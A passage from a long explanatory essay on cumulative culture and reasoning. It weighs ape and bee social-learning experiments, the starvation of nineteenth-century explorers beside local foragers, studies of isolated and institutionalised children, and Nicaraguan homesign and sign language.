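Chimpanzees may also accumulate few improvements because they stick to methods that already work. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, experimenters trained chimpanzees to get a food token out of a box by a laborious method, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that watched a skilled individual switched. When the experimenters then returned the box to its original state, most of these chimpanzees combined actions they had learned into a better method.

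Children seem to switch techniques more readily than chimpanzees. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) tested 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who had first learned an inefficient way to open a puzzle box switched after seeing a better one. Chimpanzees can evidently give up an old technique and build on what they know, but a population that does so only when the old technique becomes very inefficient will miss many small improvements.

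### Could an ape have invented it alone?

Tennie has argued that the traditions of wild apes stay within what he calls the "zone of latent solutions", the range of behaviour that members of a species can invent for themselves under suitable conditions. On this view, a young chimpanzee that watches its mother fish for termites may learn that termite mounds are worth visiting and that sticks are useful there, but it works out the technique for itself. A whole community could therefore use the same technique without any of its members having copied it.

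Tennie and his supporters point to captive apes that developed techniques thought to be cultural without having seen them done. Some chimpanzees cracked nuts or scooped up algae, and some gorillas processed nettles the way wild gorillas do. Apes have also failed to copy arbitrary human gestures.

A field experiment by Koops and colleagues suggested that nut-cracking might be hard for chimpanzees to invent on their own. They gave stones, whole nuts and cracked nuts to wild chimpanzees that did not already crack nuts. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits over more than a year, and none learned to do it. Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. The experiment also did not test whether they could have learned the technique from a skilled chimpanzee.

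van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested both invention and social learning. They installed a box that worked like a vending machine in each of two large, wooded enclosures at a Zambian sanctuary, which together housed 66 chimpanzees. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold the drawer open while putting the ball into a hole in it, and then push the drawer back.

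For three months, each group had a working box and about 75 balls. The chimpanzees were clearly interested, and each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts, but none learned to work the drawer. Thieves later took recordings of hundreds of attempts, so the surviving videos cover only part of this period. The boxes stayed for another eight months with only irregular checks, and nobody found a ball inside.

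The researchers then trained one female from each group, which took eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned to use the box, each after seeing at least nine successful attempts. Those that had watched more successes tended to learn sooner. The researchers estimated that a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as a similar one that had seen none. But one chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 successes and never succeeded.

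This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they had long failed to invent, but it does not fully refute Tennie. The observers may have learned which objects mattered and then worked out the movements themselves, a possibility that van Leeuwen and colleagues leave to future experiments. A chimpanzee might also have eventually found the solution without help, despite the long period of failure.

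Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in bumblebees. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, they trained one bee to open a box in one of two possible ways. The technique spread through its colony, and the other bees kept preferring it even after discovering the alternative. But some bees in colonies without a demonstrator also opened the box.

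*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) used a box that took two steps to open, based on a test in which cockatoos had to open five locks in order and got nothing until the last. Bees learned the two-step technique from others but did not discover it alone. If an insect can learn something it could not invent, this ability cannot be enough to explain human culture. How often a species produces such skills and how well it retains them must also matter.

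### Cumulative culture in other animals

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing cases of animals using social learning to gradually build up complex, locally useful behaviour that individuals could not learn alone. Experiments with chimpanzees and bees weaken the claim about what individuals could not learn alone, since the animals learned skills from others that they had apparently been unable to invent. But humans designed those skills and trained the first animals to use them. The homing pigeons described earlier gradually improved their routes without human teaching, but a single pigeon can find a fairly good route. Experiments have therefore shown gradual improvement in one species and learning beyond individual invention in others, but not the combination Boyd and colleagues described.

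*Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Boesch's argument, based on more than 30 years of fieldwork, that several technologies of wild chimpanzees developed cumulatively. In some places, chimpanzees crack nuts with natural hammers, or extract honey or termites from underground, using local techniques that seem to build on more widely shared ones. But researchers have to infer this history from present differences between communities, because nobody saw the techniques develop.

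In 2024 Cassandra Gunasekaram and her collaborators linked the complexity of chimpanzee tool use to migration between groups. This makes a cumulative history more plausible, since we would expect such a link if migrants bring techniques that others then extend, but the evidence is still indirect. The 2011 statement is now too strong if it means that animals cannot learn anything they could not invent on their own, though it still holds for anything as elaborate as an Inuit bow.

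Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman have proposed that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, rather than because it accumulates. This fits the newer evidence better than the claim that only humans have cumulative culture. Unlike a pigeon's route, human inventions often make further inventions possible. For example, a hotter furnace produces better metal, which people can use to make better tools, including better furnaces. Open-endedness still needs an explanation. Accurate copying, teaching, language and the ability to combine parts could all contribute to it, and so could better causal reasoning.

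### From toddlers to adults

Even a fair comparison between toddlers and apes would be weak evidence of how well adult humans reason. Most of the chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested were several years older than the children, whose brains still had much growing to do. A large human advantage in causal reasoning could appear at five or fifteen, and some of it might come from maturation rather than from what other people had taught them.

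Testing adults would bring a different problem, because they have spent decades using language, numbers and tools that earlier generations developed. A high score could reflect a better brain, a richer culture or both. Herrmann and colleagues cite research on spatial orientation in which young children had preferences similar to those of great apes, while older children had the preferences of their own culture. If culture changes how people think about space, it probably also affects how they perform on many other reasoning tests.

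Tomasello and Moll claim that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not differ much from an ape in cognition. Their experiments cannot test this, because all the children in them had grown up among other people.

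## Why did well-equipped explorers starve where local people lived well?

Nineteenth-century explorers starved or fell ill in places where foragers had lived for centuries. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich call these disasters "the lost European explorer experiment" and use them to argue that people need inherited local knowledge as well as intelligence to survive. The expeditions' records support much of this argument, but they also point to illness, bad decisions and a refusal to accept help.

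### Franklin and Amundsen at King William Island

On 19 May 1845 Sir John Franklin left the Thames with two ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*. According to Millar, Bowman and Battersby, his orders were to collect magnetic data and find a navigable passage from the Atlantic to the Pacific. Boyd and colleagues call the expedition the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. It had a select crew, an extensive library and enough food for three years.

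In 1846 the ships became stuck in the ice near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and stayed there for two winters. According to a note the officers left on the island, 105 men were still alive when they abandoned the ships in April 1848 and set off on foot. None of them got home. Boyd, in *Culture*, writes that 129 men died in all, mainly from starvation and scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C.

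The island lies in the territory of the Netsilik, an Inuit people who had lived there for centuries. Its main harbour is called Uqsuqtuuq, which means "lots of fat". Much of that fat came from seals, which are hard to catch in winter because they live under the ice and come up to breathe at holes they claw through it. Hunters looked for holes under snow, which muffled their footsteps. Each seal had several holes, so the men worked as a team to watch as many as they could. A hunter opened the crust, sniffed to check whether a seal still used the hole, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of it with snow and tethered a bit of down over the gap. When the down moved, he struck. The harpoon's head came off inside the seal but stayed attached to a line, which he held until the animal tired. Hunters also needed clothes in which they could stand still for hours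 at −30 °C.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island between 1903 and 1905. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His party survived both winters and later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

Amundsen's stay is the closest thing to a comparison case, but it differed from Franklin's in more than what he learned. He had only six companions, his ship lay in a sheltered harbour, and he knew what had happened to Franklin. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) compares the clothing, diet, shelter and transport of Franklin's expedition with those of one closer in time, led by the British explorer John Ross, which set out in 1829. Ross also met Inuit and brought most of his men home after four Arctic winters, but his party too was much smaller than Franklin's.

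The British were slow to adopt Inuit methods even after Franklin disappeared. National Geographic's *Want to Search for the Northwest Passage Like a 19th-Century British Explorer* describes search parties whose men hauled sledges themselves, each pulling as much as 250 pounds (about 113 kg). The navy also dressed its crews in wool, which is much less warm than fur. Frostbite was common among the crews but rare among the Inuit.

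### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition from Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. He reached Cooper Creek, in the dry interior, on 11 November. In December he set out for the north coast with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray. Henrich and McElreath report in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that the four men took 12 weeks' food and reached the coast in eight weeks. Gray died on the way back. The others returned to their depot on the evening of 21 April 1861, more than four months after leaving, and found that the support party had left that same day.

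The support party had buried some supplies for them. Wills and King wanted to follow their old route back towards the Darling River, but Burke chose to head for a cattle station near Mount Hopeless, about 240 km away. Wills's father later called this decision unfortunate, in a chapter that Burke & Wills Web reproduces. The men twice turned back because they could not find a route with enough water. King recalls in *Narrative of John King* that they all thought a few days' rain would have got them through.

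The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers could not make their hosts understand that they wanted to see where it grew. On 10 May Wills went looking for a nardoo tree, but nardoo is a small fern with leaves like clover. King recognised it by chance a week later. The men never worked out how to catch the fish. The anthropologist Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), explains that local people stretched a fine net of plant fibre across a waterhole at night.

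By 20 June the men had almost nothing but nardoo to eat. In *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, Wills recorded that they got four to five pounds of it a day between them, roughly 700 grams each, but were growing weaker. He and Burke died around the end of the month. In his last letter, which his father printed in *A Successful Exploration of Australia from Melbourne to the Gulf of Carpentaria*, Wills blamed the poor nourishment in their food more than a shortage of it. He also compared his situation with that of a cousin who had died with Franklin.

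By King's own account, he followed the Yandruwandha's footprints, shot birds to share with them, and treated a woman's sore arm. When they signalled that he should leave, he pretended not to understand. They eventually fed him regularly, and he was still with them when a relief party arrived on 15 September. Henrich and McElreath instead write that King, by then delusional, wandered into the desert, where the Yandruwandha rescued him.

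### Was nardoo to blame?

The edible part of nardoo is its hard spore case, about five millimetres across. Clarke's chapter describes how Aboriginal people prepared it:

1. They gathered the cases from dry mud after the plants had died. The green plant contains the most active form of a harmful enzyme, thiaminase.
2. They dropped a few cases at a time onto a stone slab and crushed them with a second stone.
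3. They washed the meal or mixed it with water, then kneaded it into dough.
4. They baked the dough in hot ashes.

The method varied. According to the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia*, people in north-west Victoria roasted the cases first, threw away the shells and ground only the spores. Edwin Welch, second in command of the party that found King, describes in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek* how women at the creek sprinkled water on the flour as they ground it, making a paste that people ate raw.

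Thiaminase breaks down thiamine, or vitamin B1. A severe lack of thiamine causes beriberi, a disease that can damage the nerves and heart. According to many modern accounts, Burke and Wills died of beriberi. As with bitter cassava, the harm would have come too slowly for them to connect it with a missing step in preparing the food.

The best evidence for thiamine deficiency is King's lasting nerve damage and his death at 33. All three men also complained of weak legs. But Wills described his arms and legs as nearly skin and bone and measured his pulse at 48, both typical of plain starvation. He also noted that the nardoo passed through him almost unchanged. If so, the men may not have absorbed its calories, and Henrich and McElreath's statement that they seemed to be getting enough is misleading. Thiamine deficiency probably contributed, but so did hunger, cold and exhaustion from the journey.

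The explorers' mistake is less clear. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* states that they ate the plant raw, but Wills and King describe days of pounding and cleaning it, and Wills calls the result bread. The Yandruwandha themselves served Wills a large bowl of the raw paste. The explorers may have skipped the washing, since Clarke notes that they never learned the early stages of preparation. But Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* points out that the traditional method only partly removes the enzyme's effect and that the Yandruwandha also ate a varied diet.

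Two other members of the expedition, Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson, got lost in late 1860 and survived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, had left them in the care of local people while he went for help. Their survival and King's suggest that nardoo was a reasonable emergency food, at least for a while or with fish. Burke and Wills may therefore have most needed to know how to make and set a fishing net.

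### Strain's party in Darien

In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the Darien rainforest in Panama to look for a canal route to the Pacific. They ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke, they could not make a working replacement, nor could they make spears, fish traps or canoes like the Cuna's. They tried to signal to each other with gunshots, but the high-pitched sound did not carry through the trees. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes travel further.

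The men repeatedly poisoned themselves by eating plants and animals, including a toad. Most of them lived on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the others.

| | Franklin | Burke and Wills | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 1845–1848 | 1860–1861 | 1854 |
| **People** | 129 | 4 | 27 |
| **Supplies at the start** | Three years' food | 12 weeks' food | Ample |
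| **Time stranded** | Two winters in the ice, then a march | About ten weeks after returning to the depot | Weeks |
| **Deaths** | 129 | 3 | 6 |
| **Likely causes** | Starvation and scurvy, perhaps with lead poisoning | Starvation, probably with thiamine deficiency | Starvation and poisoning |

### From the disasters to a conclusion

The argument that Boyd, Henrich and their collaborators build on such cases has five premises:

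1. The explorers were born with the same mental abilities as the local people.
2. The local people survived in the same places, so those places could support human life.
3. The local people had inherited techniques that the explorers lacked.
4. The explorers had every reason to invent techniques of their own, and enough time to try, but they failed.
5. Explorers who learned from local people or accepted their help did better.

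If all five premises are true, differences in inherited knowledge explain the different outcomes, and human reasoning alone does not make up for its absence. The third premise is the most secure. The objections below come from comparing the other four with the expedition records, not from a published critique.

The explorers may have been born with the same abilities as the local people, but they were ill by the time they needed to improvise. Millar and his co-authors examined whether some of Franklin's men had absorbed more lead than others and so became weaker, physically and mentally. A later chemical analysis of one sailor's nails suggested that zinc deficiency mattered more than lead. Either way, Franklin's crew are a poor test of what healthy people can work out. Burke's party was also worn out before it had to live off the land.

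**Some explorers had many more people to feed than the local groups did.** The Netsilik lived in small groups, while Franklin's officers had 105 men to feed at once. Boyd and colleagues describe King William Island as rich in animals, but in the same paper they call the habitat of the Central Inuit, who include the Netsilik, harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards. A coast might support a few skilled families but not a hundred sailors, however much the sailors knew. This objection is much weaker for the three men at Cooper Creek, who were living beside people with fish to spare.

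**Local people went hungry too.** Clarke describes nardoo as a food for hard times, and quotes a word from the nearby Diyari language, *pita-ru* ("always pounding"), as the lament of women working through a drought. A population can last for centuries even if some members starve in bad years. To measure how much local knowledge helped, we would need to compare the death rates of explorers and local people in the same season, but the stories of lost explorers cover only the explorers.

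**Two years is a short time to learn local survival skills, and the explorers spent much of their time on other things.** Franklin's men had food on board for most of their stay, so they had little reason to practise hunting seals until it was nearly too late. Henrich and McElreath say Burke's party had seven months' exposure to the desert, but the men spent most of that time marching and eating the food they carried. Wills died only about six weeks after the party discovered nardoo.

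Boyd partly accepts this point about time. He writes that two years "was not enough time" to acquire the necessary knowledge, which he thinks takes generations to accumulate. That is consistent with his theory, but it means the disasters show only that the explorers could not work out a way of life in months or a couple of years. The stronger claim that nobody could do it in a lifetime depends on how intricate the Inuit's bows, clothing and harpoons were, and the failure of Franklin's expedition does not make it more plausible.

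Some explorers refused to learn from local people. When the Yandruwandha brought cooked fish to the camp one night, Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to fire. King explains that Burke feared they would always be at the camp if they became too friendly. Shortly before, Burke had fired over the head of a man who took an oilcloth, so the two sides already distrusted each other. Wills did try to live with the Yandruwandha in early June, but they signalled for him to leave. Burke's party therefore failed partly because they could not or would not learn from people nearby, which is a different problem from being unable to invent a technique alone. Amundsen, by contrast, arrived with plenty of time and wanted to learn.

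**The examples overrepresent failures.** A party that managed well would be less likely to become famous. The Scottish sailor Alexander Selkirk, for instance, lived alone on an island off Chile from 1704 to 1709, hunting goats and making clothes from their skins. He is a weak counterexample, because the island was mild and earlier sailors had brought the goats, but a fair test would have to count people like him, as well as explorers who failed despite local help. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Lost Naturalist* recounts how Ludwig Leichhardt set out across Australia in 1848 with two Aboriginal guides and disappeared with his whole party, most likely for lack of water. Clarke adds that guides knew their own country best, and expeditions eventually travelled beyond it.

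Even the famous cases need better historical research. Phoenix (2017), in *More like a picnic party*, observes that amateur historians have written most of the literature on Burke and Wills, and that few writers have thoroughly analysed the original records. Clarke thinks an experienced guide would have greatly improved the men's chances. That is probably right, but their chances would also have been much better if the support party had waited one more day.

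### Who taught the first settlers?

The ancestors of the Netsilik were once newcomers to the Arctic, and the first people in Australia had nobody to show them which plants were safe. If newcomers need local teachers to survive, it is hard to explain how humans spread so widely.

In Boyd's account, people took some 20,000 years to spread from Africa to the Arctic Ocean. A family moving slightly further north than its parents already had clothes, shelters and hunting methods that nearly suited the new place, and only had to improve them a little. Franklin's men went from England to the Arctic within a few months, with equipment from a very different way of life.

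This answer works well for a gradual spread over land, but less well for a sea crossing to a continent with unfamiliar plants and animals, where settlers had to solve many problems quickly. They would still have brought general skills such as making fire, nets and spears, and they could have tried new foods cautiously. But Pinker's idea of improvising individuals seems most useful in this case. The pioneers' success suggests that a group with a broad stock of foraging skills can work out the local details for itself, which European sailors and soldiers could not do. Welch similarly agrees with an experienced bushman that nobody with bush skills would have starved at Cooper Creek, where there were fish, snakes, grubs and lizards, but says that King was too weak and had no such experience.

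Small isolated groups such as the Polar Inuit and the Tasmanians provide a separate test, because they apparently lost skills without moving anywhere.

### Did intelligence matter?

Some versions of the argument claim much more than the evidence from lost explorers supports. Boyd and colleagues conclude only that superior intelligence cannot by itself explain human adaptability. Henrich told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that intelligence is not the most important part of the explanation. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015) go further in *Cultural Evolution*, writing that humans are "not very bright" and that their success is "not due to" their intelligence.

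They ask the reader to imagine 20 people and 20 capuchin monkeys from Costa Rica dropped without equipment into a central African forest for six months, and predict that the monkeys would probably do better. They also cite Alexander Pearce and seven other convicts, who escaped from a Tasmanian prison camp in 1822. The men had a steel axe, but during three months in the forest they fed themselves only by stealing from Aboriginal people and eating each other.

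Nobody has run the contest with the monkeys, but if the prediction is right, the result would show that people do badly without their culture. The real expeditions also suggest this. But Franklin's sailors, Amundsen's crew and the Netsilik all had human brains, so comparing them can show that inherited knowledge matters but not how much the brain matters.

To find out how much individual intelligence matters, we would need to give different brains access to the same knowledge. A capuchin that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not learn to sew a parka or wait at a seal's breathing hole. Amundsen learned these skills in that time, which required memory, planning and an understanding of what his teachers were trying to do. The same abilities would also have helped the Netsilik's ancestors invent and improve the techniques.

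## What can children do who grow up without language or society?

Children who grow up cut off from other people often cannot speak and do badly on tests of reasoning, but they have usually also gone without enough food, affection or safety. Deaf people who live among hearing relatives without access to a language they can perceive are more informative. They invent ways of communicating and manage much of daily life, but those researchers have tested struggled with some ideas that people normally learn through language, such as exact numbers above three.

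The stranded explorers had all grown up with language, arithmetic and tools. Their failures show what happens to adults who lack local knowledge, but not how well people would think if nobody had taught them anything. Children who grow up without language or society provide some evidence on that question.

### Children found in isolation

The most famous "wolf children" are probably worthless as evidence. Joseph Singh, a missionary who ran an orphanage in Bengal, claimed to have taken two girls, Amala and Kamala, from a wolves' den in 1920. His diary describes them running on all fours and howling at night. The sociologist William Ogburn and the anthropologist Nirmal Bose later looked for witnesses and could not confirm that the girls had lived with wolves. Serge Aroles, a French surgeon who searched the archives, concluded that Singh had written the diary years after the events. The girls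 existed, but may have been disabled children whose families had abandoned them.

Victor of Aveyron is better documented. Around 1800, hunters in southern France caught a boy of about 11 or 12 who wore only the remains of a shirt and made guttural noises. *Wild and isolated children and the critical age issue for language learning* reports that nobody could establish who had abandoned him or at what age. The physician Jean Itard taught him for about five years and described the results in two reports, which *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l’Aveyron* (2011) reprints. Victor learned to recognise some written words and fetch the objects they named, but he hardly learned to speak. A Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online says he used *lait* ("milk") for everything, generally to show pleasure, and picked up "O Dieu!" from the woman who looked after him.

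Itard's teacher, the psychiatrist Philippe Pinel, thought Victor had an intellectual disability. *Jean Marc Gaspead Itard (1775-1838)* adds that the naturalist Pierre Joseph Bonnaterre had suspected the same before Itard began teaching Victor. Victor may have failed to learn because he had been alone, or his family may have abandoned him because he was slow to learn. No record of his early childhood exists to show which.

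Authorities in Los Angeles found the girl known as Genie in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her in a bedroom from the age of about 20 months, often tied to a potty chair, and had beaten her for making noise. The linguist Susan Curtiss worked with her for several years and published a book about her in 1977. By Curtiss's account, Genie learned many words and joined them into short phrases, but never mastered most of English grammar. She did far better on some spatial tests than on language. Her mental age rose year by year, which Curtiss took as evidence that she had not been disabled from birth, but a researcher who recorded her brain activity during sleep thought the recordings suggested a disability. The linguist Peter Jones later argued that Curtiss's descriptions of Genie's grammar contradicted each other.

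A pair of identical twins in Czechoslovakia recovered much further. The psychologist Jarmila Koluchova reports in *Severe deprivation in twins* (1972) that they spent 11 months of their infancy in a children's home, where records describe their development as normal. They later lived for five and a half years with their father and a stepmother who kept them in an unheated closet, often locked them in the cellar and beat them. The other children in the house were not allowed to talk to them. Their only toys were a few building bricks.

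The boys were seven years old when the authorities removed them in December 1967. They had rickets, could barely walk and had a mental age of about three. They communicated with each other mostly by gesture. Mechanical toys and television terrified them, and they had no idea what pictures were for. Koluchova had to begin with pictures of the same size and colour as the real object, and compare the two repeatedly until the boys saw the connection.

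In 1969 the twins moved in with two middle-aged sisters, who brought them up with great affection. Their IQs rose from 80 and 72 at age eight to 95 and 93 at 11, and they moved from a special school to an ordinary one. Simply Psychology's *Czech Twins Case Study (Koluchová, 1976)* says that one became a computer technician and the other a technical instructor. Both now have children and grandchildren, according to *Jarmila Koluchová*, Plháková's 2022 obituary of the psychologist.

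The twins therefore show that years of extreme isolation need not cause permanent intellectual disability. It is much harder to say why they recovered and Genie did not. They had a normal start and each other for company, and they were about six years younger when they got out. They then went to a stable home, while Genie moved between several foster homes and institutions. Any of these differences, or an undetected difference at birth, might have been decisive.

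In all these cases, it is hard to separate the effects of missing language from those of other neglect, because a child whom nobody talks to has usually also gone without proper food, protection and comfort. Malnutrition can damage the brain, and fear can make a capable child perform badly in front of a stranger. The twins gained food, safety, affection, language and schooling within about two years, so even a full recovery wouldn't show which of these caused it.

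### Romanian institutions

Larger studies of institutions deal with some of these problems. When Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, foreigners discovered that Romania was keeping large numbers of young children in institutions with poor hygiene, too little food and very little attention from adults. British families adopted some of them. The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 of these children, who were between two weeks and 43 months old when they arrived in Britain, and 52 children born and adopted in the UK.

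Prior disability is a less likely explanation here than in Victor's case. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the children entered the institutions at about ten days old on average. Few disabilities would have been visible at that age. *Do natural experiments have an important future* adds that virtually no children left before 1989. The length of their stay therefore depended largely on when they were born, and brighter children had little chance to leave early.

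Outcomes depended on how long the children had spent in an institution. By the age of six, those who had spent less than six months there were largely indistinguishable from the UK adoptees. Those who had arrived after the age of two scored about two dozen IQ points lower on average than the UK adoptees, according to Times Higher Education's *Out of a barren cradle*, although individual scores ranged from below 50 to above 130.

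Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, found that an IQ below 80 was much more common at ages six and 11 among people who had spent more than six months in an institution than among UK adoptees, but about equally common at 22 to 25. Other problems remained in adulthood, when 36% of the long-stay group were unemployed, compared with 14% of the UK adoptees. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, describe autism-like symptoms that persisted from childhood into adulthood.

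Although the adoptees had a normal rate of very low scores, they had not caught up completely. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) compared brain scans of 67 Romanian and 21 UK adoptees. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6% smaller on average, and their IQs were about 11 points lower. Brain volume was about 0.27% lower for each extra month spent in an institution. The children's weight at adoption did not explain this, which counts against malnutrition as the main cause, but the study had no direct record of what the children had eaten.

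The Bucharest Early Intervention Project went further by randomly assigning children to different kinds of care. Its researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of just under two, and drew names from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families whom the project had recruited and supported. The other half stayed in ordinary care. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in circumstances of birth, early diet and any undetected disability.

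Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 young Romanians at age 18 who had lived in institutions and been randomly assigned either to foster care or to a comparison group. Those assigned to foster care averaged 9 IQ points more. This probably understates the benefit of family life, because all but 13 children in the comparison group had also moved to families by then, and the analysis kept everyone in their original group. The foster care group still averaged only 73, compared with 95 among people from the same community who had never lived in an institution, though that comparison was not randomised.

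In the late 1950s, infant homes in Zurich kept children clean, well fed and medically cared for but gave them little attention. Many children were there because their mothers were unmarried or because Swiss rules required migrant couples to work full-time. Sand, Sticca and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of early institutionalization involving psychosocial deprivation on cognitive functioning*, traced 88 of them some 60 years later and compared them with 148 people of similar age who had grown up in families. The former residents scored two thirds of a standard deviation lower, or roughly ten IQ points, and those who had stayed longer did worse. About half of the original infants were foreign nationals, whereas the comparison group was entirely Swiss. Sand and colleagues adjusted for nationality, but because the children were not randomly assigned to the homes, differences between the groups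 may still explain part of the gap.

| Study | Children at the start | Age at latest IQ comparison | Difference in average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Romanian Adoptees | 165 adopted from Romania, 52 within the UK | Young adulthood | About 11 points lower in the Romanian adoptees who had brain scans |
| Bucharest Early Intervention Project | 136 in institutions, half of them assigned to foster care | 18 | 9 points higher with foster care |
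| Zurich infant homes | 387 in institutions, 399 in families | Early to mid 60s | Roughly 10 points lower after institutional care |

Together these studies provide strong evidence that neglect in the first years of life harms later reasoning, but much weaker evidence about culture. The children in the institutions still slept in beds, wore clothes and heard adults speaking. They mostly lacked a person who responded to them, and such a person both comforts a child and teaches it to talk. In Bucharest, the quality of the children's care statistically accounted for about half of the gain in IQ, and a measure of how securely they were attached to their caregivers accounted for even more.

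The lasting effects are even harder to attribute to a lack of culture. By their early twenties, the Romanian adoptees had spent about 20 years in well-off British homes and schools. If they had only lacked knowledge, they could have acquired it in that time. Their smaller brains and persistent autism-like symptoms suggest that the neglect affected how their brains developed.

### Deaf people who invent their own signs

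Some deaf people grow up with families, friends and enough to eat, but without a language. They cannot hear speech well enough to learn it, their hearing relatives do not sign, and they never meet other deaf people who do. They communicate with their own gestures, which researchers call homesign.

Several of the best studies come from Nicaragua, where many deaf people have reached adulthood without learning an established language. Adult homesigners there readily engage with friends and strangers and show none of the social difficulties found in autism, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. Not all homesigners have attentive families. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows a boy it calls Julio from age 7 to 12. His relatives, apart from his grandmother, took little interest in him, and he rarely went to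 school.

*Creating a communication system from scratch* explains that homesigners point to refer to things and use gestures that resemble actions. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her collaborators found that deaf children in the United States also put their gestures in a consistent order, which they had not copied from their mothers' gestures. Julio tended to use different kinds of handshape depending on whether someone caused an event or it just happened. He had no model for this in Spanish or in the gestures around him, so a single child can evidently create some of the structure found in languages.

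But homesign remains limited in other ways. When a ball rolls down a hill, English speakers have one word for how it moves ("rolls") and another for where it goes ("down"), and they can combine each with other words. Homesigners can also show one without the other. One wiggled his fingers in place to represent fluttering snowflakes. But they rarely make a gesture for how something moves and a gesture for where it goes in a row. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* cites a study in which Turkish homesigners described about half of events like the rolling ball with one gesture that showed both at once, and most of the rest with a gesture for direction alone.

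Numbers seem to be particularly hard to invent. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and her collaborators published a study of four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs, earned money and lived among people who counted every day. When they used their fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were accurate up to three, but for larger sets they were often only approximately right. They made similar mistakes when they only had to lay out as many objects as they saw in front of them, so the trouble was not just in communicating. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school could do these tasks.

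Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas helped explain the difference. They gave matching and counting tasks to 30 deaf Nicaraguans, whose counting ability varied, and ten hearing Nicaraguans. To track exact quantities well, people needed to have memorised a sequence of number symbols; living among people who used numbers was not enough. The sequence could be unconventional, and some had learned it as adults. A list of numbers is a cultural invention that takes little time to teach, but the homesigners had evidently not reinvented it in decades of handling money.

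Homesigners also had trouble understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. In a typical test, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. Participants have to predict where the first person will look. Children with ordinary access to language generally pass by about age five. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found that adult homesigners did about as well as other Nicaraguans at working out what someone else could see, but worse at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. The gap remained when the task required very little language. A lifetime of watching people had apparently not been enough for homesigners to learn this, although some people in the comparison groups also failed.

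### A new language in Managua

Homesigners founded Nicaraguan Sign Language. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. In 1974 a school in Managua opened with 25 deaf students, and by 1983 it had 251, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* gives a 1983 total of more than 400, including students at a vocational school for adolescents. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, but the students pooled their homesigns into a shared system, which younger children then learned from them.

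Researchers group signers into cohorts by the year they joined this community, so they can compare people who learned the language as children at different stages of its history. In 2004 Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked signers from three cohorts to describe cartoons that included a character rolling down a slope. Members of the first cohort often showed the manner and direction of movement at the same time, as hearing people did when they gestured. Signers who joined later more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down.

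The newer form looks less like the event, but it is more useful because a signer who has a separate sign for "down" can combine it with signs for walking, falling or flying. The form, which no adult in the community designed, seems to have arisen because children made what they learned from older signers more regular.

Later signers also found a better way to keep track of characters in a story. If a signer acts out walking and then eating without marking a change of character, the audience may think that one man did both. Signers can avoid this by labelling each character or assigning each a place in the space in front of them. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* traces how signers moved from using labels to using space.

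These changes resemble cumulative culture, because each new group of learners altered the system it inherited. It is less certain that every change was an improvement, or that one person could not have invented it alone. The clearest evidence that the changes mattered comes from tests of reasoning.

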